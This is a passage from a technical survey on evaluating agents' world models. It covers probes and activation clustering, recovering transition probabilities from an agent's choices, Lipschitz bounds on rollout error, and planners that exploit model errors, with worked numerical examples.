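Arghal and colleagues also allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then accounted for more of the actions than the real grid did, but any action is more likely to fit when more positions are allowed.

After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%, and information about its next action became easier to decode. In preliminary tests, editing the activations in a single layer at the positions where the probes worked did not change the agent's actions. Edits changed its actions only when they covered all layers at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. One possible reason is that the model can look back at the grid in its prompt, so it does not have to act on a map stored elsewhere.

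### Why distance between activations misleads

If an evaluator cannot label the beliefs and clusters the activations directly, the result depends on the distances between activation vectors, which depend on how the network happens to encode its information. Suppose the next layer multiplies the latent state z by a matrix W. Replacing z with Mz and W with WM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the network's outputs the same after every history but can greatly change the distances between its latent states.

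For example, suppose an agent's latent state contains its belief in A and a second number that is 1 when a visible but irrelevant lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Four histories lead to the latent states (0.98, 0), (0.98, 1), (0.20, 0) and (0.20, 1). The best two clusters by Euclidean distance divide these states by lamp, because the lamp values differ by 1 and the beliefs by only 0.78. An agent that stored only the cluster would have an average belief of 0.59 in either cluster, so it would always pass on the bet and lose 0.184 when its belief should be 0.98. If the network stored 0.1 instead of 1 when the lamp was on, and the next layer multiplied that number by 10, the agent's behaviour would not change, but the clusters would divide the states by belief.

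Rotation preserves Euclidean distance, so it cannot change clusters based on that distance. But it affects L1 distance and methods that round each number separately. If one pair of latent states differs by (0.3, 0) and another by (0.25, 0.25), the first pair is closer in L1, at 0.3 against 0.5. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the distances are 0.42 and 0.35, so the second pair is closer.

The same problem arises between the layers of a single network. In the transformers that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, the distances between the same histories differed before and after the MLP. In the RRXOR network, clustering the last layer would merge beliefs that earlier layers kept apart. Shai, Marzen and colleagues measured distances after the probe had decoded the activations, so their 2024 result that distances matched beliefs with an R² of 0.95 does not contradict this.

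### What to cluster instead

One remedy is to rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. Euclidean distances then no longer depend on the choice of M. But whitening gives irrelevant information as much weight as relevant information. In the lamp example, it makes the two ways of dividing the histories equally good, so the clustering does not favor the one that preserves the belief.

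Clustering decoded beliefs removes the lamp, but it requires labels to train the probe and adds the probe's error. If two decoded beliefs are within an L1 distance of 0.1 and the probe is never off by more than 0.08, the agent's beliefs may be up to 0.26 apart. Even accurate decoding may not be enough for good control. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compared several ways of encoding beliefs on eight tasks, using the same particle filter and learning algorithm throughout. An encoding from which the belief could be reconstructed well was not always a good input for choosing actions. Training the encoding for the task often helped a great deal, but it did harm when the encoding discarded uncertainty that the agent needed to decide what to find out.

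Where labels are unavailable, an evaluator can look for the shape that beliefs should form. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) did this in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The method breaks activations into features, groups related features, and looks for groups whose activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. On a small transformer with known beliefs, it recovered all five hidden processes, with an average R² of 0.61.

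The search found 13 candidate triangles in Gemma. A triangle can appear just because different features respond to different contexts, so Levinson tested whether a position in the triangle predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five candidates passed on at least one of two sets of samples. Only one of these also responded well to attempts to steer the model's output, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Without labels, it is also unclear what the corners of such a triangle represent, so they cannot be compared with an exact belief, as a belief bound requires.

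The remaining option is to cluster histories by the futures the network predicts after them. This needs no labels for hidden states, and the result doesn't depend on how the network encodes its information. For the two-state machine, the forecast of the next report is enough to determine the belief p, because the exact probability of "A" is 0.22 + 0.56p. An error of 0.01 in the forecast therefore causes an error of about 0.018 in the belief. In RRXOR, clustering by forecasts of only the next token would merge beliefs that differ only about later tokens.

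Longer forecasts require much more computation. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 59,049 sequences of ten actions, each with 1,024 possible sequences of observations, so each history requires about 60 million probabilities. Sampling reduces the computation but adds error. Even a complete set of forecasts misses hidden facts that never affect an observation. A network's output may also be less accurate than the information in its earlier layers, as Balcells and colleagues found in the models they tested.

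## Estimating the model's error from the agent's behaviour

An evaluator can also study an agent's world model using only the agent's choices. This works for systems that outsiders can give tasks to but can't inspect, and it requires no probe whose errors could be mistaken for the agent's. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on enough different goals, its choices determine the transition probabilities of its environment to within a calculable error.

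### Turning choices into probabilities

The theorem covers finite, fully observed environments with fixed transition probabilities. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to reach every state from every other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state and taking an action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent's shortfall δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of achieving a goal of depth n or less falls below the best possible chance.

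Suppose the agent can see the two-state machine, and an evaluator wants to know what its behaviour implies about p, the probability of a switch from A to B. Call each step on which the machine is in A and the agent bets on A a "try". The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the agent a goal with two branches. For the first, it must begin by passing, and the machine must then switch at most k times in 100 tries. For the second, it must begin by betting on B, and the machine must then switch more than k times.
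2. Record the agent's first action, which commits it to one branch. The tries themselves need not take place.
3. Repeat with other values of k to find the smallest one at which the agent chooses "at most k".
4. Divide that k by 100.

Each try uses two sub-goals, one for the bet in state A and one for the machine's next state. The opening action adds one more, so the goal has a depth of 201. The machine always returns to A eventually, so the agent cannot run out of tries, and its chance of success depends only on p. With p = 0.1, the chance of at most 9 switches is 0.451 and the chance of at most 10 is 0.583. The best agent therefore chooses "more than 9" but "at most 10", and the evaluator estimates p as 10/100 = 0.1. Testing every k would take 101 questions, but a binary search takes about seven.

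An imperfect agent may change its choice at the wrong k, but only where the two branches have similar chances. Those chances add up to 1, so the agent can choose only a branch whose chance is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 0.474 for δ = 0.1. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a count falls t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same limit applies below the mean. The k at which the agent changes its choice is therefore within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. Dividing by the number of tries, which is (n − 1)/2, gives the theorem's bound on the estimate p̂:

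|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the error is at most 0.032. The actual error for this machine is zero, because the agent could choose "at most 9" only if its shortfall exceeded 0.177.

### What the estimate measures

The bound contains p, which the evaluator is trying to find. An evaluator who knows nothing about p has to assume the worst case of 0.5, which raises the limit to 0.053. The shortfall is also hard to measure, because it depends on the best possible chance of success, which depends on p. An evaluator who ran the 100 tries could simply count the switches, and their frequency would have a standard deviation of 0.03. The method is therefore a roundabout way to learn about the environment, but it is useful for learning about the agent.

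Richens and colleagues describe a variant better suited to this purpose, which assumes that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, even if that model is wrong. The same procedure then returns the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. For example, an agent that takes the switching probability to be 0.3 changes its choice at k = 30. If the evaluator knows that the true value is 0.1, the model's error is about 0.2. For δ = 0.1, the uncertainty in this figure is at most 0.05. But the variant counts every mistake as an error in the model, so it will report errors in an accurate model if the agent plans badly enough.

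Rearranging the first bound shows how much a wrong model costs. If the recovered probability is off by e, then

δ ≥ 1 − 2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)e²)

If an agent acts as though p were 0.2 when it is 0.1, its chance of achieving some goal of depth 201 must therefore be at least 91% lower than the best possible chance. This limits the range of goals an agent can handle if it is too small to store accurate probabilities.

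For any fixed δ below 1, the error bound shrinks to zero as goals get deeper, but an imperfect agent's shortfall usually grows with depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for deterministic agents that choose each action from the current state and goal alone. If such an agent is not optimal, its shortfall exceeds any given value below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal.

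Deeper goals can then make the bound worse. For example, an agent might believe the switching probability is 0.11 when it is really 0.1. On the two-branch goals, its largest shortfall is 0.29 with 100 tries, 0.81 with 1,000 and over 0.999 with 10,000. The bound falls from 0.036 to 0.022 and then rises to about 0.13, although the estimate is off by 0.01 throughout.

The estimate is also poor for rare events. If p were 0.001, the best agent would choose "at most 0" in 100 tries, so the estimate would be zero. This is within the bound of 0.0033, but the KL divergence of the recovered model from the true one is infinite. Guaranteeing an error of no more than a tenth of p would take a depth of about 222,000 with δ = 0.1.

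An agent's behaviour on goals that concern only the next step reveals nothing about its model's error. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for such goals without knowing any transition probability. For example, the agent has no influence on the two-state machine, so if the goal is for the machine to be in A at the next step, every action is optimal, whatever the agent believes about p.

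### Average performance

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents planned using models they had built from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The extraction algorithm received only the agents' choices as data. It used simpler goals than the theorem does, comparing a run of one outcome with a run of the other.

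| Greatest goal depth | Mean error, 500 steps of experience | Mean error, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 100 made almost no difference, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own models. With 10,000 random steps, an agent sees each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its frequency in 100 observations differs from 0.2 by about 0.03 on average.

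Every agent had a shortfall of 1 on some goal, so the theorem's worst-case bound did not apply to any of them. The extraction still worked because their average shortfall was low. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a bound that applies when only the average shortfall is low. He calls his results selection theorems, meaning that they show what an agent must have inside it, given how well it performs.

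The proof treats each two-branch goal as a bet. Suppose the better branch succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. If the agent picks the worse branch with probability w, its shortfall is

w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

If the better branch succeeds 75% of the time, a shortfall of 0.1 means the agent picks the worse one 15% of the time. An agent with a low average shortfall must therefore choose correctly on most bets that are not close to 50–50.

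For example, suppose a second action made the visible machine switch with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, and an agent believed these probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3. With 100 tries, it would choose wrongly at 20 of the 101 values of k. Its worst shortfall would be almost 1, so the worst-case bound would be vacuous, but its average shortfall would be 0.18. Nayebi's theorem then limits the average error to about 0.36, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. The actual error is about 0.2.

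### Random choices and simpler goals

The original theorem requires a deterministic agent, but many trained agents choose their actions partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to these. The evaluator looks for the k at which the agent's more likely choice changes. With N tries, the error is at most

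√(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

With p = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and 100 tries, this bound is 0.054, compared with 0.032 for a deterministic agent. In the machine example, the agent must favour "more than 8" and "at most 10", and can favour either branch only at k = 9. The estimate is then 0.08 or 0.09, so the actual error is at most 0.02. The theorem requires δ < ½ because an agent that always chooses between the branches by tossing a coin achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about its model.

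The two-branch goals are also very complicated when written out as sequences. Even "at most 10 switches in 100 tries" includes about 19 trillion sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough. The evaluator could ask the agent to choose between a switch on the next try, which has probability 0.1, and no switch in the next s tries, which has probability 0.9ˢ. The best agent prefers the second option up to s = 21 and the first from s = 22. From the choices at s = 21 and s = 22 alone, the evaluator can place p between 0.0996 and 0.1027.

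For deterministic agents, the guaranteed error with such goals shrinks roughly as log n/n, faster than the original bound's 1/√n, but the constants are larger. With 100 tries and an optimal agent, the proof guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.09.

Refining the estimate also means comparing very unlikely events. Five switches in a row and 109 tries without a switch each have a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Because the shortfall is relative, the theorem requires the agent to choose well even between goals it will almost certainly fail, which ordinary training would give it little reason to do.

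### When the state is hidden

Cifuentes also proves that the bound for randomising agents holds when the agent cannot see the state, even if the environment gives the same observation in every state. This is because the goals still refer to the hidden states. The agent needs knowledge only to choose its first action. After that it can achieve the goals by acting at random, because it will sooner or later make the required number of tries, whether or not it notices them.

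In the two-state machine, an agent with a broken sensor could answer every question correctly if it knew that p = 0.1. It would never know whether it had achieved a goal, and the evaluator would have to observe the hidden state to find out. An agent with no memory could do equally well. The theorem therefore applies to the agent's knowledge of the transition probabilities but not to the accuracy of its beliefs, so errors from merging different histories or updating wrongly would go undetected.

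Goals about observations would avoid this oddity, but the result may fail for them. If the sensor's reports are coin tosses, the best bets on future reports are the same for every switching probability, so an evaluator cannot infer that probability from the agent's choices. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an evaluator could recover in general.

He also warns that a time penalty might make the theorem false, since acting at random would no longer be the best way to achieve the goals. A penalty can distort the estimate even when the agent sees everything. Suppose the agent knows that p = 0.1, but each step taken to achieve the goal multiplies the reward for success by 0.9. Every switch out of A delays the remaining tries by ten steps on average, so the penalty is largest for runs with many switches. The best agent then changes its choice at k = 5, and the evaluator estimates p as 0.05.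 The choice now depends on how long the machine takes to return to A as well as on p, so the evaluator would need to know that time to correct the estimate.

### Betting on observations

Nayebi avoids hidden states by asking the agent to predict observations. A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event, such as "the next report is 'A'". The agent bets for or against the event before the actions begin.

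Bets at even odds reveal only whether the agent's forecast is above or below one half. In the two-state machine, the agent bets that the next report will be "A" whether its belief in A is 0.98 or 0.80. Nayebi proves that two environments can require the same choice on every such bet and still differ in their probabilities.

The remedy is to offer the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to vary that chance. The chance at which the agent switches from the lottery to the bet reveals its forecast. Passing for 0.7 in the two-state machine already works like a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. After the first "B", the exact agent and the agent that overrates its sensor both pass, although their beliefs in A are 0.614 and 0.321 respectively. Lowering the payment for passing to 0.6 would expose the second agent's error, because the exact agent would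 still pass but the second would bet on B, which it thinks is worth 0.643.

Nayebi uses K evenly spaced lottery chances and averages how often the agent prefers the bet. If the agent's average shortfall is δ̄, the mean squared error of the estimated forecasts is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and a perfect agent, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. If the average shortfall is 0.01, the limit rises to 0.15, which in the machine corresponds to a belief error of 0.27. To guarantee a forecast error of at most 0.01, the evaluator would need 100 lotteries and an average shortfall of no more than about 0.00004. If a finite set of forecasts determines all the others linearly, the evaluator can also recover the rule for updating them.

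The same approach can detect merging. If an agent's memory is the same after two histories that call for opposite bets, the agent must bet badly after at least one of them. Nayebi turns this into a lower limit on the shortfall. For example, an agent that remembers only the latest report has the same memory after a long run of "A" reports as after a long run of "B" reports followed by one "A". The probability that the next report is "A" is 0.767 in the first case and 0.462 in the second. The agent has to bet the same way in both cases, so its average shortfall over the two is at least 0.07.

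But a set of tests can force an agent to keep a distinction only if it affects the agent's performance on them. Nayebi also shows that if two agents have vanishing shortfalls on the same suitably complete tests and keep no other distinctions, they must merge the same histories. Their memories can then differ only in how they label the groups of merged histories.

### Returning to a similar belief

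To estimate the agent's forecast after a particular history, the evaluator may have to put the agent in the same situation many times. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav assume that the environment restarts regularly, so the evaluator can wait for the history to occur again. They show that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations.

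Waiting for an exact repeat quickly becomes impractical as the history gets longer. In the two-state machine, seeing the same ten reports again takes 1,024 restarts on average, and seeing the same twenty takes about a million. Goyal and Yadav show that the evaluator can instead accept any history that leads to a belief close to the target belief. This adds a small, bounded error and requires exponentially fewer samples.

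For example, with the ten cells of width 0.1 used earlier for belief clustering, it takes at most ten restarts on average to return to the same cell after the same number of reports, whatever that number is. Beliefs in the same cell differ by at most 0.1 in the probability of A, so their forecasts of the next report differ by at most 0.056.

This substitution has two drawbacks when the evaluator is looking for an agent's mistakes. To sort histories by belief in the machine, the evaluator needs the exact belief after each one, which requires the true probabilities. The agent may also respond differently to histories that an exact Bayesian would treat alike. The exact belief is 0.614 after a first report of "B" and 0.650 after "A", "B", "B", "A", so both histories fall in the same cell. An agent that remembers only the latest report would be in a different state after each, and averaging its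 two answers would give a forecast it never makes. This second problem doesn't arise for an agent that responds only to the exact belief, but such an agent has no belief error to find.

### Certifying one transition at a time

An agent may know some parts of its environment well and others badly. Lu and colleagues therefore check each transition separately, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r and exactly r + 1 occurrences in N tries. If its shortfall on these goals is at most δ, which must be below ½, the estimate is off by at most

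1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

The next table compares this with the earlier bounds for p = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and 100 tries.

| Agent | Choice offered | Bound | Largest actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | At most k, or more than k | 0.032 | 0 |
| Randomising | At most k, or more than k | 0.054 | 0.02 |
| Deterministic | Exactly r, or exactly r + 1 | 0.017 | 0.014 |

The second term of the new bound does not shrink with more tries. In this example it stays at 0.011, so the original bound becomes tighter after about 700 tries, provided the agent's shortfall stays at 0.1.

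To certify a transition, the algorithm checks that the true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. The evaluator must already know that probability or have a good estimate of it, perhaps from a simulator or recorded data. An evaluator who knows it exactly can subtract it from the agent's implied value and does not need a bound on the difference. The certificate is more useful for showing where the agent's choices fit the real environment.

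Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone cannot provide such a map. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour is nearly optimal. The agent that believes p is 0.3 would look faultless to an evaluator with the same mistaken belief.

Their first experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and ten agents that planned with models built from 4,000 random steps. With n = 100, the new bound was 0.67% and the original one 5.31%. These figures appear to come from using the same n in both formulas, although n is the number of tries in the new formula and the goal depth in the original. At 100 tries, the original bound would be about 3.7%, still much looser. Measured errors for certified transitions fell as goals got longer, but errors for the others stayed high.

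In a second experiment, an agent had to find objects in a maze with 625 states. It reliably took near-optimal routes to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when looking for a pen and paper placed at uncertified ones. This agent also planned with an explicit model. The experiment therefore shows that the certificate can locate flaws in an explicit model, but it does not test the method on a neural network that learned to act without one.

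Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, make a related argument about agents that follow instructions in language. These agents use large language models (LLMs) to predict the results of actions such as picking up a block. An intent is the result the agent expects from an action, and an affordance is a combination of situation and action in which the real result is close to the intent. The paper proves that an agent that can achieve such intents across many tasks must have a predictive model of part of the world, though the model need not be accurate outside that part.

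In simulated tabletop tasks, planning with a partial model of this kind earned more reward than planning with a full one, because the planner had fewer actions to consider. But the choice of what to leave out matters a lot. In a block-stacking test with a perfect simulator as the world model, planning failed badly when the affordances were wrong and search time was limited.

### What it means for an agent to contain a model

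These theorems show that someone who can question an agent can compute a world model from its answers but, as Richens and colleagues point out, not that the agent stores the model in that form or uses it to plan.

An agent could store a lookup table with the answer "more than k" for every k from 0 to 9 and "at most k" for every k from 10 to 100. It would answer all 101 questions about the machine correctly, and an evaluator would infer p = 0.1 from its answers, but the agent would never have represented or calculated that number. If the switching probability changed, an agent that stored it could correct all its answers by changing one value, whereas an agent with the table would have to replace every answer that had become wrong.

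Such a table need not be very large. For the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, 101 questions about each of the 2,000 possible transitions would take about 200,000 entries. A table covering every goal of that depth would be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. So it is reasonable to suspect that a compact agent with very general abilities calculates its answers from something like a model. The proofs don't establish this, because they rely on only a small subset of those goals.

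To find out whether an agent uses a model, an evaluator has to change something inside the agent and watch how its behaviour changes, as researchers have done by overwriting beliefs in a network's activations. Behavioural recovery can still show how accurate the agent's implied probabilities are, provided the evaluator has reason to think the agent plans well.

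## Checking whether a bound tells us anything about a trained agent

An evaluator needs to know whether a bound on a trained agent's error applies to that agent and is tight enough to be useful. Five checks help determine this. The first needs only arithmetic, while the last concerns facts about the environment that may be impossible to establish.

### Compare the bound with the trivial one

A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the largest error any agent could make. In the two-state machine with an ε of 0.01, McAllester and Singh's bound is vacuous because it is about 95 and no value there exceeds 10.

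A stricter test is to compare the bound with the loss of a simple agent that needs no world model. In the two-state machine, an agent that always passes earns 7 and no agent can earn more than 9, so always passing loses at most 2. A bound of 5 on another agent's loss is not vacuous, but it is a weaker guarantee than the one for always passing. The bound of 0.56 from Subramanian and colleagues' theorem is not vacuous and is also below 2.

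If a bound is too loose to tell us anything, the evaluator can replace its general constants with values for the specific problem, which is partly how we reached the limit of 0.56. A loose bound is not evidence against the agent. Yang and colleagues' maze agent behaved optimally even where its bound was far above its actual error.

### Find out where the growth constant comes from

A planner looks ahead by feeding each of its model's predictions back in as the starting point for the next, a procedure called a rollout. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, bound the error that accumulates when the world is a graph of connected items, such as software tools that call one another. Let eₖ be the error after k steps, ε the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state, and L the model's Lipschitz constant. Starting from a wrong state changes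 the model's next prediction by at most L eₖ, so

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L eₖ + ε

A rollout that starts from the correct state is therefore off by at most ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹) after k steps. The table gives this limit for ε = 0.01.

| L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 19 million |

Halving ε halves every entry, but lowering L from 1.1 to 0.9 divides the 50-step entry by more than 100. Song and Cai also bound the reward an agent loses by planning with the model, and discounting makes this bound less sensitive to L. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the model predicts rewards perfectly and the theorem's other constants are 1, the loss over 50 steps is at most 0.94 for L = 0.9 and 5.9 for L = 1.1. This bound grows exponentially with the number of steps once γL exceeds 1.

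An evaluator can estimate L for a neural network by sampling pairs of nearby inputs and recording the largest ratio of output distance to input distance. The true constant is at least that large, but an untried pair may have a higher ratio. The CLEVER method extrapolates from sampled gradients to the largest likely value, but the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this provides no formal certificate.

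A certificate gives an upper bound on L. The easiest one to compute is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. It is usually loose, because one layer may shrink what another stretches. Suppose the first of two layers doubles one number and multiplies another by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies the first number by 0.1 and doubles the other. The product of the two largest factors is 4, but the network multiplies both numbers by 0.2. In a rollout, a constant of 4 would allow errors to explode, while a constant of 0.2 guarantees that they fade. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states that the product can be arbitrarily loose compared with the constant near a particular input, and gives the image classifier ResNet-110 as an example.

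Tighter certificates take more computation. SeqLip accounts for how closely the directions stretched by one layer align with those stretched by the next, and LipSDP turns the problem into a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem. Exact methods work only for small networks. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), even finding the exact constant around a single input is NP-complete.

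Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, extend the LipSDP approach to recurrent networks. They treat a whole sequence of steps as one deep network, with the initial memory as an additional input. They tested the method on networks that predict the levels in a system of tanks. The certified constant is an upper limit on the true constant, and the largest value they found by sampling and active search is a lower limit. The upper limit was about 1% above the lower one for short sequences and about 30% above it for long ones.

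A gap of 30% is acceptable here because the constant covers the whole sequence. If a single step had an L of 0.9 and a certificate 30% higher, at 1.17, the 50-step limit in the table would rise from 0.10 to about 150. An unstable network has no constant that holds for every sequence length.

The exact Bayes update in the two-state machine also shows why single-step constants can mislead. Just after the known start, a surprising report of "B" stretches a small gap between two beliefs by a factor of 2.1. With L = 2.1 and ε = 0.01, the 50-step bound exceeds 10¹⁴, although a probability cannot be off by more than 1. But the same report also moves the belief to a range where the next report cannot stretch the gap as much. Over two steps, the gap can grow by a factor of at most 1.13, whereas squaring the single-step factor gives 4.4.

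### What happened in graph world models

Song and Cai tested several kinds of network on simulated graphs of 50 nodes. The average constant ranged from 8.7 for a chain to 224.9 for a complete graph, where every node connects to every other. Over 32 steps, these constants allow the one-step error to grow by factors of about 10²⁹ and 10⁷³. But the median squared errors hardly changed after step 4, and at step 32 they were only 0.0005 for the chain and 0.00017 for the complete graph, which had the lowest error of all the graphs.

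Part of this looseness is avoidable. The network Song and Cai define scales each connection according to how many connections its two nodes have, so passing information along the graph cannot enlarge an error. Their formula uses the unscaled connections instead, which contributes a factor of 49 for the complete graph. Without that factor the constant would be about 4.6, although the 32-step bound would still be vacuous.

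Errors did explode in the simplest graph network. On graphs where a few nodes have most of the connections, its average squared error rose from 0.6 after one step to 4 × 10²³ after 32. Limiting how far its layers could stretch their inputs cut the number of diverging runs from 10 of 21 to 4, but the median squared error was still 0.36. Penalising large weights also left 4 diverging runs, and pushed the network towards making nearly the same prediction everywhere.

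A network that always makes the same prediction has an L of zero, but its ε can be very large. Lowering L therefore helps only if one-step predictions stay accurate. Song and Cai's proposed version limits how much the layers can stretch differences between inputs, trains on rollouts of several steps, and gives more weight to errors at influential nodes. None of its 21 runs diverged, and its median squared error was 0.00027.

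### Separate the tested histories from all histories

Theorems about worst-case error require a limit that holds after every history, but an evaluator usually has only a sample. Suppose 3,000 held-out histories contain no large error. If 0.1% of all histories had one, a sample of this size would include none of them only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of histories have a large error. This assumes that the histories are independent and come from the conditions in which the agent will work. Three thousand consecutive steps of a single run would be much weaker evidence.

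The result does not limit the size of the errors that remain. In Poupart and Boutilier's factory, where processing two defective parts costs 2,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of that mistake costs 2 on average. Rare errors are also easy to miss. An agent in the two-state machine might fail only after six wrong reports in a row, which happen with probability 0.15⁶, or about 1 in 88,000. A sample of 3,000 histories would then have only a 3% chance of including a failure. One warning sign of missed errors is that the largest error found keeps rising as the sample grows.

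An evaluator who knows the largest possible loss can still use the sample to bound the average loss. Suppose none of the 3,000 histories led to a loss above 0.01 on the next bet. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.001 of all histories lead to a larger loss. No bet in the two-state machine can lose more than 0.8, so the average loss is at most 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0108 a step. If the sample represents every stage of the run, the average loss over a whole run is at most about 0.11, though the worst-case limit is still 8.

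When the average error is not enough, the evaluator can search for histories with large errors, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist. Hamelbeck and Schiffer warn against relying on sampling alone. If the evaluator measures the errors with a probe, testing more histories will not show whether the agent or the probe made them.

### Test the model on the plans it will choose

A model's errors on an agent's past behaviour can be smaller than its errors once the agent starts planning with it. A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan may rank highly because it is good or because the model overestimates its value.

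For example, suppose 100 plans are all worth 7, and the model's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be 9.5 on average. With 10,000 plans it will be about 10.9, which is more than any agent in the two-state machine can earn. Testing the model on randomly chosen plans would reveal no bias.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in released world models that predict the features of future camera images. One of their planners, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences in each round, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and centres the next round's samples on them. The researchers ran its current plan in a simulator after every round.

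On the Wall task, which involves getting through a door between two rooms, the planner's success rate with the DINO-WM model peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. An evaluator with a simulator can run the same test, and Tian and colleagues suggest starting with about 50 problems.

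Measures of whether the model's predicted future looked unusual were at best slightly better than chance at separating failed plans from successful ones, both on Wall and on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Keeping actions within the range of the training data raised success on Wall from 39% to 52% but lowered it on two other tasks.

A more effective repair used a small network to infer the planned actions from the predicted states. The planner penalises plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall to 76% without retraining the world model. The failed plans there had exploited position labels in the training data that did not match the images. A model retrained with corrected labels reached 82%.

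Gradient-based planners have a similar problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that they can drive a model into latent states that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors are large. The paper proposes correcting the trajectories that the planner produces and continuing to train the model on them.

### Limiting rollouts where data are sparse

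A designer can also make the agent rely less on its model in unfamiliar situations. Gupta and Lee (2026), in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, do this with DreamerV3, an agent that learns its policy from imagined rollouts. Their method tracks a score that is meant to fall as a rollout moves into regions with sparser training data. When the score drops below a threshold, the agent stops adding up predicted rewards and estimates the rest with its critic, a network that predicts value. Another version shifts towards the critic gradually.

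Gupta and Lee prove that value updates under this rule converge, but the updates can converge to wrong values, so the proof does not limit the model's error. They also present a theorem that stopping a rollout earlier never increases the random variation in the values used for training. This is not true of every critic. For example, if the critic gives 1 or −1 depending on which state comes next, but continuing the rollout would always lead to a total of 0, stopping early adds variation.

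Stopping a rollout early also replaces model error with critic error. With L = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, shortening the rollout from 14 steps to five lowers the limit on accumulated prediction error from 0.28 to 0.06. But the experiments used a discount factor of 0.997, so if the critic is off by 1 after five steps, the value used for training will be off by about 0.99.

The experiments covered five tasks, with ten training runs per method on each. In Cheetah Run, a simulated running task, the average return late in training rose from 653 to 790 with the abrupt rule and to 816 with the gradual one. In Walker Walk, it hardly changed. For the Atari game Pong, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which method did best.

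Some of the gain in Cheetah Run remained when Gupta and Lee trained the extra networks but did not use them to stop rollouts, so better returns are not evidence that the score detects model errors. The score also starts at zero in every rollout, so it gives no initial warning when a rollout begins in an unfamiliar state. Gupta and Lee say it is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

### List the assumptions that data cannot confirm

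A bound may also depend on a known set of states, a minimum mixing rate or fixed dynamics. In an open environment, data can contradict these assumptions but cannot confirm them. Suppose the two-state machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step of jamming permanently. A thousand steps of data would contain no jam about 90% of the time, so a designer could easily miss this third state. But the third state lowers the mixing rate from 0.2 to 0.0001, which raises Boyen and Koller's limit on expected divergence from 5ε to 10,000ε.

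Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LEON*, are unusually clear about what their error estimate leaves out. LEON is a network that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change by making S small updates to a latent state. At the end of the prediction interval, the latent state is off by at most

(ε + C/(2S)) × (e^L − 1)/L

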